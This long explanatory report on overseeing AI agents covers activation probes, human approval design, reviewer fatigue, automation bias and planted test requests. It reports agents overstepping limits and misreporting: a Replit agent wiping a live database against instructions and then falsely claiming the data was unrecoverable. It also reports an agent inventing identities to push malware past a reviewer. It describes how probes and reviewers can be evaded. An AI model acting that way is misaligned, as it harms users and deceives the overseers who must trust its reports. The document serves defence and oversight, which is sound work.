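A linear probe works on activations directly, and most individual activations have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a program that converts them into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. It learns to do this from ordinary, unlabelled text. Each nonzero entry tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a postal address. A probe can use this list in place of the raw activations.

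The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses such a probe to find personal information (names, addresses, phone numbers and emails) in messages to its AI agents, so that it can remove it before processing the messages further. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built the system with Rakuten and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. The system passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs beside the main one, and the autoencoder translates that model's activations into a list of 32,768 entries.

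The developers trained the probes on artificial messages to protect customers' privacy, then tested them on real ones. The probe that used the autoencoder lost much less accuracy on the real messages than probes on raw activations did. On one measure it scored 96 per cent, while the same small model scored 51 per cent when asked to find the personal information itself. Language models that performed about as well as the probe cost 10 to 500 times as much.

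The evidence for autoencoders is weaker than the evidence for probes in general. Goodfire acknowledges that most earlier studies found them no better than raw activations, and suggests that the artificial training data and the Japanese text may explain why its own results differed. A small conventional classifier trained for the task also matched the autoencoder probe at finding the exact extent of each item, and beat it at finding at least half. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that autoencoders helped when computing power was limited, but recommends combining a probe with a written prompt when more is available. It makes sense for a deployer to try a plain probe first.

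### Limits of a probe's score

A score of 0.97 means only that the activations resemble those of the harmful examples. A reviewer can't tell from it what the agent was trying to do or whether the user had permission. A company's own security tester and a criminal may produce very similar activations because they ask for the same things. The reviewer can at least use scores for each piece of text to find the right part of the log.

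An alarm from a probe therefore needs investigation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring. Above them are a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

Probes are also less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, as the Gemini probes were on long prompts. Reflection AI trained Iris on long agent sessions, and the language models it tested did better than Iris on standalone requests at low false alarm rates. At its stricter threshold, Iris caught 92 per cent of the harmful sessions that the automated attacker generated but only 73 per cent of those from real use.

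A probe can also miss a kind of misbehaviour it wasn't trained to detect. Iris is designed to detect cyberattacks, so it is unlikely to stop an agent that deletes a database while trying to fix a login error. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes for one kind of agent misbehaviour, cheating on a task to get a good score. A probe for careless deletions would need its own labelled examples, and a firm may have very few.

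Determined attackers are even harder to stop. Google found that its methods did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence. Reflection AI reports a better result. When it replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the estimated share that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.3 to 0.6 per cent, but the attacker had never faced the probe and so could not adapt to it. Anthropic had testers attack its two-stage system directly, and they found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours. This is the most encouraging of the three results, though it concerns a probe backed by a classifier in a narrow field. Alfano and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model could itself learn to evade a probe.

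Each probe is also specific to one model. The weights in *w* are fitted to that model's activations, so a deployer who replaces the model has to train the probe again and choose a new threshold, but can reuse the labelled examples.

Before letting a probe block anything, the deployer can run it on several weeks of its own traffic without acting on the scores, as Anthropic did. A person can then read a random sample of the flagged sessions to estimate how many are false alarms. To measure the catch rate, the deployer has to add sessions known to be harmful, including some much longer than the training examples, and count how many the probe flags.

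## Designing a human approval step

When a probe raises an alarm or a rule holds back a deletion, a person often has to decide what happens next. Coding tools such as Claude Code can show the approval request on screen while someone is using them. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* point out that a program running overnight has no user present to answer a request. It pauses for approval only if its developer has built that in. The developer has to decide what triggers a request, who receives it, what they see, how long they have, what happens if they don't answer, and whether they can change the action or only refuse it.

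### What triggers a request

Fixed rules that sort actions by type usually determine which ones need human approval. AWS suggests also basing the rules on circumstances such as the time of day, the source of the request, how often the agent has made similar requests and whether anything unusual has happened recently. For example, a $50 refund at noon might go ahead without approval, while the thirtieth such refund at 3 a.m. goes to a person.

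Many tools let the reviewer click "always allow", which AWS calls a persistent trust grant. This saves time on routine work, but the reviewer approves future actions without seeing them. Permission to restart the test server covers one command on one machine, while permission to run any shell command includes deleting every file the agent can reach. AWS advises deployers to limit each grant to a specific command, pattern of values or resource, and to make it easy to revoke. High-risk actions should not qualify, or the reviewer should have to renew the grant at set intervals.

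### Who receives it

The person who gave the agent its task knows best what they wanted, but they also want the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people should not approve actions that benefit them, and that employers should drop targets that reward reviewers for volume. Using a separate reviewer takes time, so it makes more sense for payments and deletions than for edits to the user's own draft.

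Adding reviewers can make each of them less careful. Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring system and, by writing down everyone's role, found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. A request sent to a team's shared inbox carries the same risk. It is better to send it to one named person, with a deputy who takes over after a set time.

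UT Austin suggests that irreversible and destructive actions require either approval from two people or an emergency procedure with extra checks. Two approvals help most if each person decides before learning the other's answer.

### What they see and how long they have

The approval screen should show facts from infrastructure above the agent's own account, as the screen for deleting a volume does. AWS also recommends saving the full record of the decision, including the agent's reasoning and data sources, before sending the request. The reviewer can then open the record in the same secure application where they approve or refuse the request.

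The deadline should depend on how much harm a delay would cause. A request to delete an old backup can wait until the next morning, but a request to replace a failing server may need an answer within five minutes. If the deployer sets no deadline, the agent may wait all weekend for a reviewer who is on holiday.

If nobody answers in time, the request can go to a second reviewer and then to a manager. If they don't answer either, the usual fallback is to block the action. UT Austin says silence must never count as permission. The blocked agent can still report why it stopped and what state the system is in, and prepare the next request without carrying it out.

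Blocking an action is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it, for example when an agent tries to switch off an overheating machine. The deployer should identify such cases in advance and either allow the action automatically or create an emergency procedure. UT Austin's emergency procedure requires stronger proof of identity, more detailed logging and a review afterwards.

### Changing the action

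If an agent proposes a $450 refund and the right amount is $45, a reviewer who can only approve or refuse has to send the request back. Letting the reviewer correct the figure is faster. But the corrected refund is a new action, so the program should check it against the budget and other rules again. The program should also tell the agent what changed. If a reviewer removes one of three machines from a deletion request and the agent doesn't find out, the agent may later act as if all three had been deleted.

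A reviewer who refuses an agent's request should give a reason. An agent that learns only that its request failed may look for another way to get the same result.

### Binding the approval to one exact action

UT Austin uses an incident from July 2025 to illustrate the danger of vague permission. SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit and had repeatedly told it not to change the code. The agent still ran a destructive change on the live database, erasing records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. No person had seen the exact change before it ran.

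The slides recommend that a person approve an exact action and never a goal such as "fix the grades and notify everyone". The process has five steps:

1. The agent prepares the complete request, with every target, value and recipient, but does not carry it out.
2. A program outside the model checks the request and computes its digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the request.
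3. The reviewer reads the request and approves it. The program records the digest, the reviewer's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a number that works only once.
4. Immediately before the action, the program computes the digest again, confirms that the approval is still valid and unused, and checks that the relevant facts have not changed.
5. The program carries out the action and writes a receipt of what actually happened.

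The digest stops the agent from substituting a different target, so it would have blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of the wrong virtual machines. The single-use number prevents one approved refund from going out twice, and the expiry time prevents someone from using a forgotten approval a week later.

The digest detects changes to the request, but not to the circumstances that justified approving it. Suppose a reviewer approves deleting an unused volume at 10:00, and a booking service starts writing to it at 10:05. The digest still matches, even though the volume is now in use. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. In UT Austin's example, an agent may publish a make-up quiz for one student only if the student has made no attempts and nobody has already published the quiz. The program rechecks both conditions just before publishing. If either has changed,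 it stops and prepares a new request.

The digest also detects changes only in the data it covers. In an exercise from the slides, an agent has approval to publish grades for 120 students, and then one score changes. If the digest covers only the course, the assignment and the number of students, it still matches, and the agent publishes a grade that nobody approved. The digest has to cover the file of scores too.

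A deployer can also recheck too much. The time of the last write to a busy volume changes every few seconds, so requiring it to stay the same would cancel every approval. It is better to recheck the condition that mattered to the reviewer, such as "no program has written to this volume since 3 March".

### Approving a plan, a batch or a single step

Asking for approval at every step can overwhelm the reviewer, while asking only once at the start means the decision can't take into account what the agent learns later. How much work each approval should cover depends on the actions involved.

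| Unit | When it suits | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | The agent can undo the steps and name them in advance | The agent departs from the plan | A program rejects any action outside the plan |
| Batch | There are many similar actions, such as 40 refunds | One bad item goes unnoticed | The screen puts unusual items first, and the reviewer can remove them |
| Single step | The action is irreversible, or its details depend on earlier results | Too many requests | Few actions qualify |

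One task can use all three. A user might approve a plan to clean up a company's customer records, then a batch of 200 corrected addresses, and finally the permanent deletion of one duplicate account. Approving the plan should not authorise that deletion, because the agent had not yet identified the duplicate when the user read the plan.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing actions in batches because a reviewer can then judge related actions together. Forty refunds of $45 may each look reasonable alone, but they look suspicious in a list showing that they all go to the same bank account.

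### Attention as a budget

Every request uses some of the reviewer's attention. For the agent that makes 400 calls a day, reviewing every call for 30 seconds takes 200 minutes, while reviewing only the 20 changes takes 10. A reviewer with 20 minutes a day could spend 30 seconds on each of the 19 reversible changes and have more than ten minutes left for the permanent deletion.

Each person needs a single budget that covers every agent they supervise. With ten such agents, reviewing even 20 changes from each would take 100 minutes a day.

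Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, goes further and argues that extra requests can make a system less safe. He simulates a reviewer who is fully reliable up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse:

*R* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far, and *R* is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. With *C* = 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The chance falls to 60 per cent by the 45th review and reaches its minimum of 20 per cent at the 65th.

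Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents. An automated guard scored each action for risk and either let it run or escalated it to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because the guard let it run or because a tired reviewer missed it. The table shows how many dangerous actions got through at the best escalation rate and when the guard escalated everything.

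| Capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through when everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For *C* = 25, the best policy sends 80 of the 125 actions (64 per cent) to the reviewer, far more than the reviewer can handle reliably. It does so because even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, whereas every action the guard lets through runs. Dangerous actions were also unusually common, since Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. The 64 per cent rate is therefore a poor guide for an ordinary agent, most of whose actions are harmless.

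Suppose the 400-call agent takes one dangerous action at a random point in the day. By the same formula, a reviewer with *C* = 25 stops it about 29 per cent of the time if they review all 400 calls, and every time if they review only 20 and the dangerous one is among them. Escalating 20 calls is therefore safer as long as the sorting rules include the dangerous call more than 29 per cent of the time.

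These figures come from a simulation, and Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. That assumption is largely why escalating everything performs worse in the simulation. The formula also has no term for rest, and it gives a fresh reviewer perfect accuracy. Real reviewers make mistakes, and Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands they saw.

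The risk labels are also open to dispute. Turan labelled the actions himself, then had a language model label them in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one. Two human reviewers with different attitudes to risk might disagree just as much, so a deployer should write down what counts as dangerous before asking anyone to approve actions.

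Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many routine ones. When the guard escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, adding 50 of them gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When the guard escalated 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. Limiting how many requests an agent can send a reviewer per hour would make this attack harder, provided that requests above the limit wait and the agent can't proceed without an answer.

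### Utah's acne prescriptions

Review can also loosen as a system builds a track record. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a sample. Published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's own post.

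| Stage | ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription | One physician approves each prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews prescriptions daily |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | A physician reviews a sample each week |

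To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, ABC News reports. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

The agreement target is reasonably demanding. If physicians would agree with only 90 per cent of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The absence of serious harm is much weaker evidence. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would have a 37 per cent chance of seriously harming none of the first 100. Over 500 patients that chance falls below 1 per cent, but an AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61 per cent chance of seriously harming none of the 500.

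That may be acceptable for acne creams, because a patient can usually stop using one before it does serious harm. It would not be acceptable for an agent that deletes databases, because one rare error could be catastrophic and a later review could not reverse it.

### What agreement measures

An earlier pilot in Utah, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows how much the definition of agreement matters. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Agreement rose to 97 per cent after a second physician reviewed the cases, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. If the target were 95 per cent, Doctronic would pass only if the second figure counted. The deployer should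 decide which figure counts before the results arrive.

The choice of reviewer also matters. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and the state has started an independent review. Nolla reports that clinicians already agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations before the pilot, so its target only requires it to do about as well as before. Physicians who see the AI's prescription first may also agree too readily. A stronger test would have them write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's.

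Disagreements also differ in importance. Doctronic rates each one by medical risk, and none it had reported after about three months was rated above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. At that point, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. A deployer could require that none of an agent's disagreements with its reviewers would have caused serious damage, regardless of the overall disagreement rate.

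Clinicians review Doctronic's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before the AI can approve others in that class by itself, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. A separate review for each type of task is sensible for agents too, because 250 correct changes to server memory are no evidence that an agent can manage user accounts.

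### When to tighten review again

It must be possible to tighten review as well as loosen it. After one serious harm, prior approval should return for that type of action, at least until someone finds the cause. It should also return if agreement falls below the original target. The count should restart with a new model, a new tool or a different group of users, because the record describes the old system.

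Checking a sample is a good way to detect a general decline but a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 100 of them. If agreement fell from 95 to 85 per cent, the physician would find about 15 disagreements instead of 5. But if only five of the 1,000 prescriptions were dangerous, the sample would have about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one. Reviewing every reported side effect helps to catch errors that the sample misses, but only those that patients notice.

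Changes of stage should also be recorded. In an ordinary company, review often loosens because a busy reviewer starts clicking "always allow", and nobody can later say when or why. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla's safety protocol part of a signed contract, and all parties must sign any change to it. According to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state also expects companies to publish a pilot's current phase and the dates it changed phase.

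For the 400-call agent, a person could approve the first 100 reversible changes before they happen, which would take just over five days at 19 a day. The person could then review the next 400 afterwards, over about three weeks, and check only a sample of later changes. The permanent deletion would still need its second key, however good the agent's record was.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep reviewers attentive but do not test them. Researchers have tested several of these methods in other kinds of work.

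Direct evidence supports **deciding before seeing the AI's answer**. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An approval screen could likewise ask for a provisional decision before showing the agent's reason.

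**Rotation and breaks** draw on research from the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report occasional double jumps of its hand. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour, but alternating half-hours of watching and rest largely prevented this decline. Approving requests is less monotonous than watching a dial, so half-hour shifts are only a starting point.

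**Planted errors** are dangerous requests that the deployer adds on purpose and never carries out. A reviewer who misses one may need a break or more training. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people in a simulated baggage search often missed targets that rarely appeared. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback helped them stay alert when targets became rare again.

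None of these experiments involved approving an agent's actions, so a deployer should test a measure on its own reviewers before relying on it. Too much friction can also backfire. If reviewers must type a justification for every request, they will soon paste the same sentence each time, so it is better to require one only for irreversible actions.

Some of the proposed measures monitor the reviewer's behavior. A program can track whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or whether complex requests get no more time than simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues also propose a new signal, whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that all this is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge staff performance. The data would then also become less informative, because a reviewer who knows that short review times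 look bad can leave a request open without spending that time reviewing it.

Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired. A deployer with few resources could start by limiting the length of each review shift and planting a few dangerous requests a month, at different times of day.

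## Measuring how often human approvers catch harmful actions

Planted requests also let a deployer measure how often approvers catch harmful actions. In an Anthropic experiment published in August 2026, 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) refused a planted dangerous command. The testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study, worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

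Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue accounts for only a small part of the misses, though. If every tester had stayed as alert as at the start, about five out of six dangerous commands would still have gone through, so breaks and shorter shifts can't prevent most of the misses.

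Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic's article does not say how the vendor chose when to show it. If the timing wasn't random, part of the decline may have another cause, because people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts and could be overrepresented among those who reached the fiftieth prompt.

### Approvals in ordinary use

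Users of Claude Code refuse 3 per cent of permission prompts. Testers late in a long session refused 5 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, which is hardly higher than the users' rate for all prompts. The comparison is rough because the testers and the users are different people.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allow every shell command and another 43 per cent who allow any program in a language such as Python. The second rule is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62 per cent of users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands,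 and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

Users can refuse a harmful command only if they are prompted to approve it. If a quarter of harmful commands arise in sessions without prompts, and users refuse 13.6 per cent of the rest, approval stops only about 10 per cent of all harmful commands. The advance permissions would lower that figure further.

Approvers also let seriously harmful actions through in real projects. Anthropic had a language model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was about as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. The catch rate is unknown because nobody counted the harmful actions that users refused. But the result is evidence against the idea that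 people click through prompts only when nothing is at stake.

### How far the 13.6 per cent applies elsewhere

The test environment probably made the testers less careful. A developer who approves deleting a folder in someone else's practice project loses nothing, and may reasonably assume that the vendor has a copy. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The command was also clearly dangerous, and a subtler one would presumably have got past more testers. Nobody knows the net effect, so a firm's own approvers could do considerably better or worse than 13.6 per cent.

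Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was deciding whether to replace prompts with an automated reviewer. The reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and Anthropic announced the replacement in the same article. The count of 143 may still be right, but the company chose the setting and the kind of danger. Repeating the test independently with developers working on their own code would be more useful than using a larger sample of testers.

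Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment gives a catch rate but no false alarm rate. Even with these gaps, it is strong evidence against assuming that a person who sees an obvious danger on the screen will usually stop it. A deployer that relies on approval prompts should have evidence that its own approvers do better.

### Automation bias in medicine

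A tester who approves a dangerous command may never have read it. Not reading a command differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Automation bias is easier to measure in medicine, where a doctor can look at both the AI's diagnosis and the scan.

Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without, at least two weeks apart. The researchers randomized which round came first. This crossover design shows what each clinician would have concluded about each scan without the AI.

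The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent with the AI. Correct AI diagnoses fixed clinicians' mistakes in 833 of the 8,000 readings, but wrong ones misled clinicians who had been right on their own in 132. Those 132 readings made up 45.5 per cent of the mistakes they still made with the AI.

The AI was wrong in roughly 9 per cent of the readings, and these are the ones that matter for an approver. The study's counts imply that clinicians diagnosed about 77 per cent of these scans correctly by themselves, but only 67 per cent when they could see the AI's answer. The researchers had told them not to rely on the AI completely, and the screen showed the AI's confidence in its answer.

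All the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious. A deployer therefore can't learn from its approvers' own accounts whether they are paying attention.

The researchers proposed withholding the AI's diagnosis in the range of scores where it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated from the two existing rounds that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent, but they did not test the method on clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores the same idea for predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients.

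Dermatologists are also vulnerable. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020), 302 people, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed pictures of skin lesions, first alone and then with an AI's estimated probability for each of seven diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent with the AI's help.

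The researchers then altered the AI so that it favoured a random wrong diagnosis wherever it had favoured the correct one. Among the 155 people in this comparison, a median gain of 9.5 per cent became a median loss of 6.3 per cent, and participants at every level of experience did worse than they had alone. All of them had made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so deciding first clearly doesn't remove automation bias, though it may reduce it.

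When the untampered AI contradicted them, experts changed their diagnosis 30 per cent of the time if they were confident and 54 per cent if they were not. The least experienced participants tended to change theirs even when they were confident. An approver who doesn't know a system well is likely to defer to the AI too.

Explaining the AI's reasoning may not help much. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* on a randomised survey in which hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients from written cases. Some of the AI advice was systematically biased, and explanations did not meaningfully offset the bias.

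### Judges and a risk score in Kentucky

People can also ignore a machine, which is the opposite of automation bias. In 2011, Kentucky required judges who set bail to consult a risk assessment, a score for how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime before trial. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2018 study in which Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared judges' decisions before and after the change. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those with low or moderate scores.

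By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. These figures show that an overseer's behaviour in the first months can be a poor guide to later years, so a deployer that measures its approvers only once, just after training them, may get a catch rate that doesn't last. The figures don't show whether the judges or the scores were right, since a judge may know something about a defendant that the score leaves out.

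*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a later study based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, reports that judges invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions while coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. This suggests that following or ignoring a machine is weak evidence of how carefully a person has checked it. An approver under similar pressure might refuse the requests that would create work for them and approve the rest. Their refusal rate would look healthy, but it wouldn't measure how many harmful actions they caught.

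### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation in industrial plants takes over the routine work and leaves human supervisors the cases it can't handle ("Ironies of Automation", 1983). But operators keep their skills and stay familiar with the state of the plant by doing routine work, so better automation gives them less practice and leaves them less prepared when it fails.

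Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." A developer who lets an agent write the code gets less practice at finding bugs and knows less about the code. As the agent improves, its errors become rarer, so the developer has even less reason to look for them.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the next version may produce more of them, which makes careless approval even easier.

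The evidence for the whole argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on the loss of skill and vigilance among users of automation, developers' own accounts of losing focus, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is different from approving a deletion, and none of this evidence measures how a group of approvers changes over months of supervising agents. A decline in approvers' skill and vigilance seems plausible, but its size is unknown.

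Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan, and agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Approvers also get little feedback. People learn from mistakes they find out about, but most careless approvals do no harm because most requests are safe. An approver can therefore go for months without learning that they would have missed a dangerous request. Approvers can get that feedback from planted requests.

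Rest should help with fatigue, but it won't restore skills people have lost by not using them. To address skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regularly doing the underlying work without AI. Experience may delay the loss. Thirteen of the 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had at least seven years of programming experience, most of it presumably from before agents existed. Someone who learns to program with an agent may never acquire the skill.

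### When people do catch the harm

Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they refuse permission prompts for single commands. This suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. Nobody has published a test of planted harmful plans to match the test of commands.

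The medical studies also include two in which people working with AI did better than either alone. In the knee study, clinicians alone were right 87.2 per cent of the time, the AI alone about 91 per cent, and clinicians with the AI 96.4 per cent. Clinicians working with the AI caught two-thirds of its errors and departed from a correct AI diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time. Most deployers would welcome an approver that accurate. Tschandl and colleagues found a similar benefit when the AI support was good.

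Those gains vary widely with experience. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI help raised generalists' detection of cancers from 64.6 to 92.5 per cent, but expert dermatologists' only from 84.2 to 86.3 per cent. The generalists also raised more false alarms. All of these studies used selected images under experimental conditions. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a commentary from August 2026, warns that in a clinic the lesions are unselected, the lighting is imperfect and the dangerous case may look nothing like the examples the AI learned from.

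In July 2026, people also stopped an agent that was trying to deceive them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents that had internet access on a hacking challenge, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval.

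SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, describes how Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the proposed change would install malware. The agent edited the code to look harmless and argued with him, and a second fake account claimed to have reviewed the change and found it useful. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

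AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, but adds that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". The outcome depended on people staying vigilant, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. It also depended on luck, since Demir was an outsider with no duty to review the change, and a project can't rely on outsiders to step in. One success is too few to estimate a catch rate.

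### What separates the good results from the bad

| Case | What the person could check | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted command | The text of the command | Allow or refuse, then return to other work | 13.6% refused |
| Plans in Claude Code | A short proposal for work they had requested | Accept or reject the proposal before work began | 39% rejected, for any reason |
| Knee scans | The scan itself | Make a diagnosis | Right in about 67% of readings where the AI was wrong |
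| Malicious code change | The code, which they could run in isolation | Decide on one disputed change | Stopped |

The number of decisions alone does not explain the pattern. The knee clinicians read 200 scans and averaged only 9.4 seconds on each when they had the AI's help, yet they caught most of its errors. They differed from the coding testers in at least three ways. They had evidence that did not come from the AI, their task was to reach a diagnosis rather than let someone else's work continue, and the AI was wrong often enough, about once in 11 readings, to make checking seem worthwhile.

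Demir also had independent evidence once he ran the code. Until then he had only his own reading of it and the arguments of two fake accounts, and he was starting to waver. Users who reject plans also have something to compare the proposal with, because they know what they wanted the agent to do.

These comparisons are between very different kinds of work, so they suggest causes but don't prove them. A deployer could test the idea by making approval require a small diagnosis. For example, before the approve button becomes active, the approver could have to answer "Which system will this change?" by choosing from three options, one of them correct. If approvers then catch more of the planted requests, the extra seconds per approval are worth it.

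### Planting requests for one's own approvers

Airports have used planted threats for decades. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors of this kind canaries. A deployer can do the same with approval requests:

1. Write harmful requests that the agent could plausibly make. Some should be obvious, such as deleting the live database, and some subtle, such as paying a regular supplier whose bank details changed yesterday.
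2. Make sure that approving a planted request does nothing. If the system ties each approval to one exact action, it should never issue a valid approval for a planted one. Check this with a dummy target before involving any reviewers.
3. Tell reviewers that planted requests exist and what the results are for, but not when to expect them.
4. Choose the moments at random across the whole shift, and record how many requests the reviewer had already handled.
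5. Have someone examine the ordinary requests that reviewers refuse, to work out the false alarm rate as well.
6. Tell the reviewer the truth immediately after the decision, so that a miss becomes a lesson and a catch doesn't start a search for a fault that doesn't exist.

The approval screen must look normal during a test. If a planted deletion names a volume that doesn't exist, the lines from the cloud provider will be blank, and reviewers will soon learn to recognise the tests. The deployer needs a dummy volume with a realistic history, or a program that supplies realistic facts for those lines.

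Warning reviewers about planted requests makes them more alert. That would distort a single experiment, but it matters less if the deployer keeps planting requests permanently, because reviewers then work under the same conditions in which they are measured. If the deployer stops, the measured catch rate no longer applies.

Planting too many harmful requests also distorts the result. The baggage-search experiment suggests that reviewers who see a planted request every hour will catch a larger share than reviewers who see a real danger once a year. One planted request in every 100 is a reasonable starting point, though real dangers are probably much rarer.

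Reviewers may also start to dismiss alarming requests as tests. They should refuse anything dangerous, whether or not they think it is real. If a refused request is not on the list of planted tests, someone has to investigate it at once.

### How many planted requests are enough

Suppose *n* planted requests give a catch rate of *p*. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

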